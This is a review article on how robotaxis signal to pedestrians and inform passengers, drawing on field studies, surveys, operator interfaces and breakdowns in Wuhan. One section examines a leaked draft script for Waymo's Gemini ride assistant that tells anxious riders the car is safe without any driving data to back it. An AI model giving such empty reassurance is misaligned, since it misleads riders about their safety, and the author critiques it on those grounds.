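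- a face whose eyes looked from side to side before it smiled beside the words "I am giving way";
- a picture of a car with the words "Giving way", together with a moving light above the windscreen;
- the moving light alone, which narrowed and blinked like an eye when the car gave way.

The researchers analysed video of 520 pedestrians and collected 64 survey responses. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 had noticed a display before deciding and 10 said it had influenced them. More than 80 per cent of the pedestrians on video kept a steady pace, whatever the display.

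If anything, pedestrians crossed more slowly when the car displayed the face. They took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.6 seconds when there was no display, and they looked at the car for 2.9 seconds instead of 1.9. Large and colleagues attribute this to curiosity, which is plausible because some people stopped in the road to take photographs. Crowding may also have slowed them. The car drove for about the same time with each display, but 276 pedestrians encountered it with the face and only 99 without a display, so the crossings may have been busier when the face was on.

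The survey also found that clarity depended heavily on the design. Fifteen of the 18 people who answered about the blinking light found it unclear, while 15 of 23 rated the face's clarity positively. In an earlier street test that Rouchitsas and Alm review, passers-by in a parking area found a roof-mounted light bar hard to understand, and most felt safer with a manually driven car whether or not the light bar was on. Another test in their review used cardboard signs and traffic-light sounds at a crosswalk. Pedestrians were more confident about crossing when the sign read "Please go" and more hesitant when it read "Stop".

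### Testing signals on recruited participants

Other researchers recruit people and tell them where to walk, but use a real car. This gives more control than filming passers-by and more realism than a headset.

In *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), Loew and colleagues gave 30 young adults, mostly students, a cover story and guided each of them to 12 encounters with a disguised car on the premises of the Technical University of Munich. People began to cross earlier when a light band pulsed slowly to show that the car was giving way, with or without an extra lamp aimed at them. The researchers report no such gain when the band only lit up in a person's direction to show that the car had detected them. Participants liked all three designs about equally.

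Wang, Motamedi and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians*, found that a car's external display had no effect on how quickly pedestrians decided to cross. Participants stood at crosswalks on a University of California test site and pressed a key when they would have crossed. A panel on the disguised car's roof showed words such as "Stopping", a pedestrian-crossing symbol, or a pair of eyes that opened. The words and the symbol did make participants feel safer, and participants found both more effective than the eyes.

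Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, used a car that really was driving itself. They told participants that the backup driver on board was not intervening. Participants did not know that the car would always stop at the crosswalk. A coloured light on the front bumper affected decisions to cross when the car braked gently, but was not effective when it braked aggressively.

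This result is fairly reassuring, because these participants seem to have given the car's motion more weight than its light, and a light is a poor reason to step out while a car is still approaching fast. The people in Leeds who trusted a failing light band over the car's motion had first seen the band work many times, which may explain the difference.

| Study | People | Effect on behaviour | Effect on opinions |
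|---|---|---|---|
| Clamann | Passers-by | 12% said they used the display | 46% said a display makes deciding easier |
| Large and colleagues | Passers-by | Slower crossing with a face | Face and car picture clearer than an abstract light |
| *Go Ahead, Please!* | Recruited | Earlier crossing with two of three signals | All three signals rated positively |
| Wang and colleagues | Recruited | No change in decision time | Safer with words or a symbol |
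| Izquierdo and colleagues | Recruited | Signal effective only with gentle braking | Safer with signal and gentle braking together |

### How often people signal to drivers

Designers often justify external signals as a replacement for the driver's eye contact and gestures. This argument is weaker if pedestrians seldom rely on such cues from drivers.

Large and colleagues note that observers of ordinary traffic disagree about eye contact. Some consider it important, while others, including Moore and colleagues, found little of it when people and drivers negotiate at the roadside. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite a study in China in which more than half of pedestrians did not look for vehicles after arriving at the kerb, although all of them looked while crossing. Many pedestrians would therefore miss a signal that appears while they are still on the kerb.

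Rothenbücher and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which drivers were more likely to stop for pedestrians who stared at them. A roof light can't replace the stare, because the stare is a message from the pedestrian to the driver. The researchers point out that pedestrians don't need to give a robot "the look" if it follows fixed rules about when to stop.

In Nottingham, 63 of the 520 pedestrians made a hand gesture to the apparently driverless car. Forty-seven were thanking it, and only nine, fewer than 2 per cent of all the pedestrians, were signalling that they wanted to cross. Some of those who gestured may have believed there was a driver, since only 33 of the 64 people surveyed were sure that the car was driving itself.

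These figures suggest that people at a marked crossing would lose little they rely on if cars had no driver. Gestures could still matter elsewhere. People may wave a car through only rarely, but precisely when its movements have left them unsure, as happened at Stanford.

### Automated cars in ordinary traffic

Disguised cars have human drivers, so they can't reveal the mistakes that real software makes. Researchers study those mistakes in recordings of automated cars on public roads. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed publicly available videos of such cars. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, Brown and colleagues documented unclear communication between automated cars and pedestrians, and passengers who had to apologise for what their car had done.

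The passengers apologized even though they had done nothing wrong. People outside want somebody to acknowledge the problem, and the passenger is the only person in the car. But the passenger may know no more than the pedestrian about why the car stopped, and waving someone across would be dangerous if the car were about to move. A screen that shows the passenger the car's next move would therefore also help people outside.

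Tran and colleagues also mention research on drivers who honk at automated cars. A honk usually calls for a reaction from another driver, which a passenger cannot give.

Videos that people choose to post are useful for showing what kinds of misunderstanding occur, including some that no experimenter would have thought to stage. They are a poor guide to how common such problems are, because people are less likely to post uneventful rides.

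### Taking advantage of a cautious car

When a pedestrian and a driver meet where neither clearly has priority, each wants to go first, but if both go, they collide. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait because a collision is so much worse for them and the driver may not stop. Millard-Ball used game theory to predict that people would exploit automated cars, which they can count on to be cautious.

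A simple version shows why. Let *B* be what the pedestrian gains by going first, *C* the cost of being hit, and *p* the chance that the car will not stop. Stepping out pays if:

> (1 − p) × B > p × C, or equivalently p < B ÷ (B + C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that being hit is 9,999 times as bad as having to wait. A selfish pedestrian then steps out only if the chance that the car will not stop is below 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to stop for 1 in 1,000 people who step out, and automated cars for 1 in 100,000, the pedestrian waits for human drivers but walks out in front of automated cars.

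Observers have seen some of this behaviour. Large and colleagues cite a disguised-car study in which pedestrians played with the car to test its sensors, and another that recorded aggression and "griefing", a video-game term for deliberately spoiling things for others. In their own study, a group of students walked into the road and up to the side of the car, and two others followed it to its parking place. Some pedestrians also delayed the car without ill will by stopping to photograph it.

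None of this shows how common exploitation is or will become. Nearly everyone at Stanford and Nottingham simply crossed the road, but most were probably meeting an apparently driverless car for the first time. People can't take advantage of a car until they learn that it reliably gives way, and residents of a city with thousands of robotaxis have far more opportunity to learn this.

The model also assumes that pedestrians know how reliable the car is. An automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Someone who steps out believing that automated cars always stop may be trusting one that has not detected them or is too close to stop.

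### Should a car be labelled as driverless?

A label matters in this model because it lets pedestrians tell which cars are automated. If half of all cars are automated but unlabelled, the average chance that a car will not stop is about 1 in 2,000, and the pedestrian waits for all of them. If the automated cars carry a marker lamp, the pedestrian can step out only in front of those. Without labels, stepping out would be worth the risk only once about 91 per cent of cars were automated.

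This is a reason for caution about marker lamps on private cars that otherwise look ordinary. It hardly applies to current robotaxis, which people can already recognise by their roof sensors and company markings.

A label may also change behaviour less than the model predicts. In a disguised-car experiment by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018), a "self-driving" sign did not reliably change the gap in traffic that people would accept, though most noticed that the vehicles looked different.

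Labelling self-driving cars has benefits to weigh against the risk of exploitation. Some pedestrians say they need to know when a car is driving itself, and a label would save them from looking for a driver who isn't there. A label can also make people more patient. One participant at Stanford said that a human driver who crept forward as the car did would have provoked "a really negative reaction", but was less bothered because the car was autonomous. Such patience helps the operator, but it isn't clear that being patient with a car that edges towards them makes pedestrians safer.

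Overall, the street studies provide little evidence that labelling the cars helps people cross. A stronger reason for labels is to help people seek redress, and a company name and car number do that better than a lamp.

### Why headsets and streets disagree

Tran and colleagues note that headset studies tend to find clear benefits from signals, while tests with real vehicles have more varied results. Separating ratings from behaviour resolves part of the conflict. People tend to say they like a clear signal in both settings, but the faster crossing seen in headset studies often does not occur on real streets.

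One likely reason is that people on the street miss the signal. More than half of the Nottingham respondents who were waiting to cross had not noticed a display before they decided, whereas a participant in a headset has little to do except watch the next car.

People also may not know what a signal means. *Go Ahead, Please!* describes tests of the same family of light signals in several places, so the results are easier to compare than those from tests of unrelated designs. In a simulator in Leeds, people crossed sooner with a slowly pulsing band than without a signal, and sooner still with flashing headlights, which they already knew. In a BMW simulator, the band improved crossing times when participants had learned its meaning. On a test track in Turin, the signals did not seem to affect decisions to cross, though one of them may have made people more confident.

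Safe-D, a research programme at Virginia Tech, reports that relatively few participants understood its light displays even after seeing them several times, and that people were unsure where to look when there was more than one vehicle. The programme suggests that road users may need training.

Many street studies also leave little room for a signal to help. At a zebra crossing where a careful driver brakes early for everyone, pedestrians can already tell that the car will stop, and a signal can't make them much surer. Experimenters can program a virtual car to behave ambiguously, but it would be irresponsible to drive a real car that way often around passers-by who have not agreed to take part.

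A signal can probably help people who notice it, understand it and need it, as the headset studies found, but those studies exaggerate how often all three conditions hold. The street studies are better evidence of how an unfamiliar signal affects pedestrians going about their day, but they don't show how the same people would respond after encountering it every day for a year.

### Are external signals necessary?

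De Winter and Dodou reviewed the arguments over whether external interfaces are a necessity or an overcomplication. Tran and colleagues cite this review as evidence that researchers still have not settled the question.

Sceptics can point out that pedestrians coped without signals in the disguised-car studies, relied mainly on distance and speed when signals were present, and seldom needed gestures. Moore and colleagues conclude that the car's motion may be enough in routine interactions. Every additional signal can also fail, distract people or be directed at the wrong person, so it should be added only if its benefits justify those risks.

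Supporters can reply that "routine" is an important qualification, because street studies are far too small to detect rare but serious misunderstandings. Even if none occurred among 520 pedestrians, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 170, since at that rate there is still about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. A city's robotaxis meet that many pedestrians very quickly. The hidden drivers were also careful and braked in a way other people understand, which software may not always do.

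Both sides could be right about different situations. Whether a signal is needed depends on when it appears, who it is for and what form it takes.

A car that brakes early for a pedestrian at a marked crossing hardly needs a message, but the stopped car in the mid-block scene does. The studies above mostly tested the first situation, so they give little reason to leave people uninformed in the second.

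The people in these studies were also mostly young, and many were students. A blind pedestrian can't watch a car slow down, and a cyclist behind a stopped car can't see its front display or the pedestrian crossing ahead. Large and colleagues acknowledge that cyclists and drivers behind the car will need other solutions.

The street evidence favours signals that people already understand. Plain words and familiar symbols did better than blinking lights and animated eyes, and gentle braking made a light more effective. An operator with a limited budget should therefore improve the braking first. After that, a warning before a stationary car pulls away would probably be more useful than another signal that a car will stop when pedestrians can already see it stopping for them.

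## Surveys, interviews and accompanied rides: what people say they want to know

Experimenters choose which messages to test, so they may never test the one people want most. To find out what people want, other researchers have ridden along with passengers, interviewed regular customers and surveyed the public, most of whom have never been in a robotaxi.

### Thirty first rides in Guangzhou

First-time riders have no habits yet, which makes it easier to see what affects their trust. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) examines how trust develops on the road and how the rider, the system's design and the traffic affect it. In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues recorded what riders said when their trust changed.

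Researchers accompanied 30 people through Guangzhou, China, in cars run by the robotaxi company Pony.ai, with nobody in the driver's seat. Each ride covered about 15 kilometres of city streets in 40 minutes. The participants, aged 18 to 36, thought aloud. Every two minutes they rated their trust from 1 to 7 and, if they could, explained any change. A screen showed what the car had detected and its planned path.

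Trust rose over the ride for 11 people, fell for one, stayed level for two and fluctuated for the other 16. Wang and colleagues conclude that it generally increased. That is plausible, but the riders' reasons for these changes are more useful than the overall trend because trust fluctuated for more than half of them.

Most of the reasons participants gave were about driving, with 143 comments about the car's behaviour and 36 about its screen. Trust rose when the car kept its distance, braked smoothly and gave way to people on foot or on two wheels. It fell when the car did something unexpected, such as cutting across a bus's path at an intersection or failing to slow down on a hill.

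The screen helped some riders. One trusted the car more after a small motorcycle appeared on the display, and started looking at the screen again when the traffic became complicated. But more than half of the comments about the screen were negative. Riders complained that it updated late, left out essential traffic information, and showed bicycles and tricycles identically despite their different sizes. The last complaint may be unfair, since software can distinguish the two and still use one icon for both. But passengers can't tell whether the display is simplified or the car has failed to distinguish the vehicles, so a simplified display may lower trust without good reason.

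Another rider lost trust after a lane change that seemed "very incomprehensible". The screen displayed planned paths, so this rider was probably shown the change in advance but not the reason for it. Someone else felt uneasy when a sprinkler truck reduced visibility, but accepted that this did not affect the car. If the sensors can follow traffic through the spray, a short notice explaining this would inform the rider as well as calm them.

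These riders were probably more curious than most. Thirteen of the 30 were interested in technical details, and one wanted to know which mapping method the car used. They rode with two experimenters, could not use their phones, and had to rate their trust about 20 times, all of which encouraged them to look for reasons to trust or distrust the car. Wang and colleagues describe no breakdowns, which is when riders would need information most.

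### What regular riders don't know to ask

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 29, who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months. Most had used Apollo Go. Some had ridden only once or twice, and one had ridden more than 100 times. Deng and He also took 22 rides and kept diaries.

Interviewees liked being able to see the route and the pricing rules, and they did not expect the car to take a detour to raise the fare. But they also reported gaps in what they learned about timing, costs and the car's operation, and some were unsure what to do in an emergency. Deng and He turn these findings into a design framework that follows the trip:

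- When hailing a car, riders can set their preferences.
- At pickup, the service helps them find the car, taking the surroundings into account.
- During the ride, the car explains its behaviour.
- After drop-off, riders can give feedback, and it is clear who is responsible for dealing with it.

The framework covers stages that most passenger experiments miss, because those experiments start with the participant already seated and end before the participant has to get out.

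One weakness of interviews is that people don't ask for information they think they already have. Some interviewees assumed that the cabin camera was only for calls and did not record, which Deng and He identified as a misunderstanding. An operator that added only the information riders asked for would not correct this misunderstanding.

The researchers' diaries recorded problems that a customer might forget by the time of an interview. One car kept reminding the researcher to fasten the seat belt but set off before they had. Some cars don't start until the belt is fastened, so a rider used to those could reasonably think the reminder meant there was still time.

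The diaries also describe an app that lets riders choose the colour of the car's roof light. One interviewee enjoyed having their own colour waiting for them, and the colour may make the car easier to find. Pedestrians, however, cannot tell that a rider chose the colour and that it doesn't indicate what the car will do next.

### Blind and low-vision passengers

In *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) took 16 blind and low-vision people, seven of them totally blind, around city and suburban roads in groups of up to three. They rode in an ordinary people carrier with a human driver, who did not interact with them so that they could imagine the vehicle was driving itself. Each group talked during the ride and again afterwards in a laboratory. Nobody rode in a driverless car, so what they said about using one is partly prediction.

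The idea of a driverless car was less strange to participants than the researchers might have expected. One said that if they couldn't see the driver, the car "might as well be driverless", and others described their everyday travel as "blind faith". But Ma and colleagues warn that this trust is fragile because, without a driver, passengers may blame the whole system for a single unexplained manoeuvre.

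Participants wanted to decide how much to hear. "We want the information on demand," one said. "We don't want it constantly." Street names, turns and the expected journey time helped them keep track of where they were. One wanted to ask the car "what just happened?" after a sudden stop. Opinions differed about descriptions of the scenery. One participant enjoyed hearing from their partner that workers were pulling a building down, while another suggested a "tourist mode" that passengers could switch on.

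Some details could be worse than useless. One participant said that hearing the car announce a bicycle at six o'clock would be almost like mockery, and another felt the same about descriptions of things they couldn't see. But a sighted rider in Guangzhou trusted the car more because it displayed a small motorcycle, perhaps because the rider could check the display against the street. A passenger who can't check an announcement gets little evidence from it that the car detects things well, and can usually do nothing about the bicycle.

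The most urgent needs came before and after the ride. A parked electric car is nearly silent, and one participant complained that honking the horn isn't enough to find it. By the second honk they had started to locate the sound, and then it stopped, so they wanted a continuous sound. Participants also wanted to know where the door handle was and whether the doors were locked. Another participant warned that an automatic door, though convenient for sighted people, could open into a blind passenger.

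At drop-off, participants worried about a pole blocking the car door and wanted to know whether the car had stopped on the driveway, across it or at the path to the front door. A helpful taxi driver would often mention these things unprompted. A blind participant in the earlier audio experiment valued the same kind of description.

Participants generally preferred speech to signals they could feel. One suggested connecting the car's cameras to Aira, a service whose human interpreters normally describe what a phone's camera shows. If an interpreter was available, they could point out a pole that the software had left out.

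### Should a self-driving car be recognisable?

Surveys reach people who would never volunteer for a ride but may still have to cross the road in front of a robotaxi. For *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) surveyed 4,860 people in Britain at the end of 2021 and 1,890 in the United States in early 2022. They also asked some of the same questions of 80 developers, other professionals and interested observers, whom they loosely call experts. The table shows how many in each group agreed with three statements.

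| Statement | UK public | US public | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself" | 86% | 78% | 46% |
| Companies must be able to explain their vehicles' actions | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| Pedestrians would get used to not being able to communicate with the vehicles | 22% | 26% | 38% |

The public and the experts disagree much more about recognisable cars than about explanations, but the expert group is small and not representative. Tennant and colleagues recruited it through their contacts and two Reddit forums, nearly 90 per cent were men, and only 37 of the 80 said they were involved in developing the technology. The British report also gives the share of experts who reject the first statement as 61 per cent, which can't be right if 46 per cent agree with it, but the gap with the public is wide whichever figure is wrong.

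The survey had no question about the experts' reasons, but they may have been thinking that people would exploit labelled cars. Clear majorities expected other road users to cause problems for cautious self-driving cars, and a label would make those cars easier to pick out.

The public's answers are good evidence that people want to be able to recognise these cars, but weaker evidence that they want a lamp. The statement they agreed with did not specify how to make the cars recognisable, and people readily agree with statements that mention no drawbacks. Robotaxis with visible roof sensors arguably meet the demand already, so the turquoise lamps that some regulators allow would mainly help on ordinary-looking private cars.

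Eighty-six per cent of British respondents also said the cars must follow the same rules as other road users, and 66 per cent rejected letting them use their faster reactions to drive closer to other vehicles. The cars could blend in and still be identifiable, just as learner drivers in Britain follow the same rules as everyone else but display a plate, though Tennant and colleagues see a tension between the two aims.

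The earlier experiments and street studies found little evidence that labels help people cross, but the survey did not ask about crossing. People may want a label so they can keep their distance, complain to the right company or know what kind of machine it is, and crossing times don't measure whether a label helps with those things.

Demand for information may have changed since 2021, when few people in Britain could have encountered a driverless car, but there is little sign that the British have become more comfortable with the cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found them the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars.

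### Why riders are more confident

People who have taken a robotaxi are much more confident in the technology than people who have not. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reports a survey of 773 people in five American cities with robotaxis and 3,000 people nationwide. Seventy-six per cent of riders were confident about riding in a fully automated car, compared with 34 per cent of people in the same cities who had only seen robotaxis and 20 per cent of the general population.

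The market-research company treats the gap between riders and non-riders in the same city as a sign that experience builds trust. But people who already trust the cars are more likely to choose to ride, which alone could produce the gap.

JD Power found that 76 per cent of riders were confident, compared with 34 per cent of non-riders, but this gap could arise even if riding changed nobody's mind. In an invented group of 1,000 residents, 360 are confident before anyone rides. If 38 of them and 12 of the others then take a robotaxi, and all keep their opinions, the percentages are the same as JD Power's (38 of 50 riders and 322 of 950 non-riders). Confident people need only be between five and six times as likely to try the service. Having so few riders is realistic, as *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles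 County had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service.

Riding probably does have some effect on trust. In Guangzhou, the researchers measured trust during the ride, and it rose steadily for far more people than it fell for, though those riders had volunteered. But in the 2023 edition of the American survey, 51 per cent of riders maintained high trust during a ride, according to CBT News, so about half may have been confident before they got in.

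A better test would offer free rides to a random half of a group that included sceptics and compare the confidence of the two halves. Researchers would have to keep people who declined the offer in their assigned half, because dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. Even if riding raised confidence, the increase might not be justified, because one uneventful trip provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

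Hearing more about self-driving cars may build less confidence than riding in them. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that Americans' confidence in the cars was not keeping pace with their growing awareness of them. Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, is slightly more optimistic, but says many people are unwilling to give up the wheel completely.

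The 2024 survey is more useful on what people want from a service. The features that mattered most to respondents included a button that connects to local emergency services, sharing the car's location with the authorities, and being able to set the route beforehand. Most passenger experiments have instead tested running explanations of the driving. People may care more about whom they can reach if something goes wrong than about these explanations. JD Power added questions about remote support to the 2026 edition, and the answers could show whether riders know how much help to expect.

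The 2024 survey also found that 77 per cent of riders would choose a robotaxi over a human-driven car at the same price if they wanted to have a private conversation. That choice makes sense if they know when the cabin is recording, but if they share the Chinese interviewees' mistake about the camera, they are relying on privacy they may not have.

### When wishes and experiments disagree

In the British survey, 51 per cent of those who answered questions about zebra crossings expected pedestrians to want to communicate with self-driving cars just as they do with human drivers. But in the Nottingham street study, hardly any pedestrians signalled that they wanted to cross. The street study is better evidence of how often pedestrians signal, because people answering a survey may remember a few awkward encounters and forget the many times they crossed without a gesture.

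The blind passenger's wish to ask "what just happened?" deserves more weight than the trust ratings in the simulator experiment by Du and colleagues, which explanations after the event did not raise. Participants in that experiment could often see why the car had braked. A blind passenger may have no way to find out except by asking, and may want to know even if the answer doesn't increase their trust.

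Requests for more detail on the screen are harder to judge. The riders in Guangzhou wanted a fuller picture of the traffic, but Omeiza and colleagues found that specific explanations made passengers more anxious when many of those explanations were wrong. People who ask for more detail probably assume it will be correct. An operator should find out how accurate its detailed messages are before adding them.

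These studies also leave out many people whose wishes might be different. Nobody in the Guangzhou rides or the Chinese interviews was over 36, and the Guangzhou participants all reported no sensory impairments. Ma and colleagues included older people and blind people, but only as passengers. A blind pedestrian who has to work out whether a silent car is about to move has different needs from a blind passenger.

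Some requests are easy to test. Researchers could ask blind participants to find a parked car that honks a few times for one group and plays a continuous sound for the other. They could record how long participants take and how often they reach for the wrong car. To test drop-off, they could park beside a pole in a closed car park and see whether a spoken warning helps people get out without walking into the pole.

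## What robotaxi operators show, and what riders were told when cars broke down

Robotaxi operators have already had to decide how much their cars explain and who answers when a rider calls for help. Several large breakdowns have since tested those decisions.

### Waymo's screen

Before designing a display, Waymo's researchers rode in ordinary cars and watched how passengers keep track of what the driver is doing. Ryan Powell, the company's head of user experience, gives an example in the Institute of Design's *Designing for Trust in Urban Systems with Ryan Powell of Waymo* (2025). A passenger busy with a phone feels the car slow down, looks up, sees the driver watching a jogger, and goes back to the phone. Waymo designed its screen to replace that glance at the driver.

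Waymo's passenger screen shows the car on a simplified street, with its planned path in green. If the car is yielding to someone in a crosswalk, the screen highlights that crosswalk. Short messages appear in what the designers call the status layer. In Waymo's example, the screen reads "yielding to pedestrians" when the car has stopped for longer than usual, which tells the passenger both what the car is doing and why. The designers use sound sparingly. One use, according to Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, is to explain sudden braking for something the passenger could not see.

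The designers chose what to draw partly to build riders' trust in the car. At first they drew surrounding traffic from the car's laser measurements, which cover only the sides of a vehicle that face the sensor. Riders saw half-drawn vehicles and concluded that the car could not see well, so the designers switched to solid shapes. This probably made most riders' beliefs more accurate, because the software had already detected those vehicles. But riders cannot tell from a solid shape how certain the detection is, because a lorry looks the same whether the software has a clear view of it or only a few measurements.

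Riders also asked why the picture had no buildings. The designers added them from Google Maps, so a building on the screen is no evidence that the sensors have detected anything.

Showing traffic cones on the display increased riders' trust more than almost any other addition. Riders were nervous at roadworks, which can appear within hours, and wondered whether the car understood them. The software already recognised cones, so the designers only had to display them. A rider who sees the cones can tell that the car has detected them, but not that it understands the roadworks, because a car can detect every cone and still drive round the wrong side of them.

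Objects missing from a car's display are hard to interpret too. In *Comparing Robotaxis*, Bryant Walker Smith describes rides he took in San Francisco and Wuhan in early 2025. In San Francisco, his Waymo passed a tent beside the road, probably with someone inside, and the display did not show it. A rider can't tell whether the software missed the tent or the designers chose not to show tents.

### Ten years from patent to roof signal

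In December 2013, when Waymo was still a project within Google, its engineers applied for a patent on a car that detects a pedestrian about to cross, decides how to respond, and notifies the pedestrian. The patent, Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), lists a physical signalling device, an electronic sign, lights and a loudspeaker as ways the car could notify the pedestrian.

In 2018, Waymo's cars had no special signals to show what they were about to do. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reports that the company was concentrating on software that could cope with unpredictable pedestrians. Ford's test cars had a blinking display above the windscreen, and the start-up Drive.ai was testing vans in Dallas with text on their sides.

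A patent does not commit a company to building anything. Powell's account suggests one reason for the delay: Waymo started in the suburbs of Phoenix and met roughly 30 times as many pedestrians and cyclists when it moved to San Francisco, where its cars at first waited too long for everybody. The cars now edge forward at a four-way stop when they are about to take their turn, which Powell calls legible motion. But pedestrians told the researchers they were still unsure what to do when a car had stopped or was coming to a stop.

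Maruccia's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two signals Waymo added to the roof display in 2023. Shifting grey and white rectangles mean the car is yielding to pedestrians. A yellow pedestrian symbol warns drivers behind the car that someone is crossing, and could also stop a cyclist from overtaking into that person's path. The roof already had a symbol of a rider getting in or out, which Waymo's *Keeping riders and other road users safe with Safe Exit features* (2023) presents as a warning that a door may open.

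Waymo uses its yielding signal when a car has stopped or nearly stopped, which is when the street studies suggest a signal is most useful. The intended meaning is more questionable, because Powell says it is both "we see you" and "it's okay to cross", and most reviewers advise against instructions like the second. The rectangles contain no words, so some pedestrians may not get either meaning. Powell admits that the problem is unsolved, and says Waymo studies examples from the street to see whether the signal changes people's behaviour as intended.

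### Baidu's screens and help buttons

Smith saw less information on the rear screen in Baidu's newer Apollo Go cars than in its older ones. The fifth-generation screen displayed other road users and the car's planned path, but the sixth-generation screen displayed neither, so a rider could no longer check whether the car had detected a bicycle. Some riders may not mind the change, since riders in Guangzhou complained that another company's cars displayed traffic late and crudely.

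The cars also gave spoken warnings. On a congested freeway, an automated voice warned Smith not to get out, though there was no apparent reason for the warning. On another trip, the car stopped abruptly near an exit ramp, and the voice said that the emergency brake had engaged, then repeated the warning. The second message was more useful, but it didn't include the reason the car had braked.

Both companies' general help lines took several seconds to answer. Waymo's agent could make the car pull over. In the Apollo cars, Smith found no way for a rider to end the trip early, though he did not ask an agent to do it. When the software needs help, Apollo's remote staff can drive the car using controls like those in a vehicle, so a rider may depend heavily on the connection between the car and the support centre.

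### A draft script for anxious riders

In December 2025, Jane Manchun Wong published *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, which presents instructions she had found in the code of Waymo's app. The instructions run to more than 1,200 lines and set out how an unreleased voice assistant, based on Google's Gemini model, should behave during a ride.

The draft treats worried riders differently from critical ones. If a rider asks "Is this safe?" or says "That seems close", the assistant is supposed to acknowledge the feeling and then make a brief, confident statement about safety. In the sample answer, it says that the Waymo Driver, the company's driving software, "sees all around the vehicle" and is designed to keep a safe distance.

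If the rider questions a driving decision or mentions a crash in the news, the assistant must never "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" it. The assistant should decline, make a general statement about safety, and direct any complaint to the app.

There is a good case for this ban. According to Wong's list, the assistant can adjust the temperature, music and lights, look up the car's location and call support. Nothing on the list lets it find out what the driving software has detected or decided. If a rider asked why the car had braked, the assistant could only guess. Kaufman and colleagues found that wrong explanations can undermine confidence in a car even when it drives well. After a collision, a wrong guess could also affect whether a rider gets out into traffic.

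But a lack of data only justifies admitting that the assistant doesn't know. Elsewhere the draft handles this well. When a figure is missing, the assistant must not invent an answer and should tell the rider that it can't find one. But it tells a worried rider that the car is designed to be safe. Like the empty reassurances discussed earlier, this statement would be the same after a near miss as after a normal manoeuvre. Answering "That seems close" with a remark about safe distances also nearly breaks the bar, because it implies that the distance was fine.

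The assistant's lack of data is also partly Waymo's choice. The car's screen can already display "yielding to pedestrians", so the company could let the assistant read the status layer aloud without adding anything. This would particularly help blind riders find out why the car has stopped. Even without that change, the script could say more honestly, "I can't tell why the car braked. The screen may show the reason, and you can ask Support." The draft does direct riders with an urgent safety concern to the pull-over and support buttons, or to 911 in a true emergency.

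Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina told TechCrunch that the company was always tinkering with features, some of which "may or may not come to our rider experience".

### The assistant that Waymo released

In the summer of 2026, Waymo introduced a Gemini assistant in its new Ojai cars. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, the assistant works independently of the driving software and has no access to real-time driving data. Riders can ask it to request a pull-over, whereas the assistant in the draft could only point them to the button.

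The announcement does not describe how the assistant responds to anxious riders or to questions about the driving, so Wong's document is evidence of what Waymo was considering in 2025, and riders may hear something different now. The argument about guessing still applies to the released assistant because it also lacks driving data.

The Ojai has three screens. Someone riding alone in the right rear seat gets full controls on the nearest one, while the others may show only the trip status or music. Calm Mode dims the rider's screen and leaves very little trip information on it. That is reasonable for someone who wants to rest, as long as a breakdown notice still reaches the rider.

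### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports of stopped Apollo Go cars at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A message on the cars' screens promised staff in five minutes. The Chinese wording, in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), begins with a request to stay in the car with the seat belt fastened. The English version in AP's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* omits this request.

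That rider waited ten minutes and pressed the SOS button. An agent answered within about 20 seconds, blamed a network fault, offered a refund and had the rider get out, although the on-screen instruction was to stay inside.

Two riders on elevated roads fared much worse. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* includes their accounts, and Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) adds details about one of them, a man named Lu.

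| Rider | Message in the car | Attempts to get help | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, just after a turn | Stay inside, belt on, staff in five minutes | SOS call answered in seconds | Got out alone after more than ten minutes |
| Zhou, elevated road | There is a problem, don't open the door | Support answered after a long time and promised a specialist | Passing traffic police rescued her after at least an hour and a half |
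| Lu, elevated ring road | A "network issue", about 30 minutes after the stop | Calls from the screen cut off, hotline eventually answered | Police arrived with a company driver after about two hours |

Accounts of the help button differ. Lu called the SOS system useless in one interview, but Wang reports that Lu also said his car left the main carriageway only after the system responded. In Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), a rider called Luka, probably the same man, said the police arranged for someone to drive the car to safety. These accounts could all be true if the button failed at first and worked later. Another rider told local media that the button brought no response at all (fnnews, 2026).

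Reported waits also vary. *Baidu driverless taxis break down across Wuhan* (Vit, 2026) reports waits of up to 30 minutes, while Gioino (2026) reports waits of up to two hours. Riders who got out quickly had less reason to contact a journalist, so these stories can't show how long a typical rider waited.

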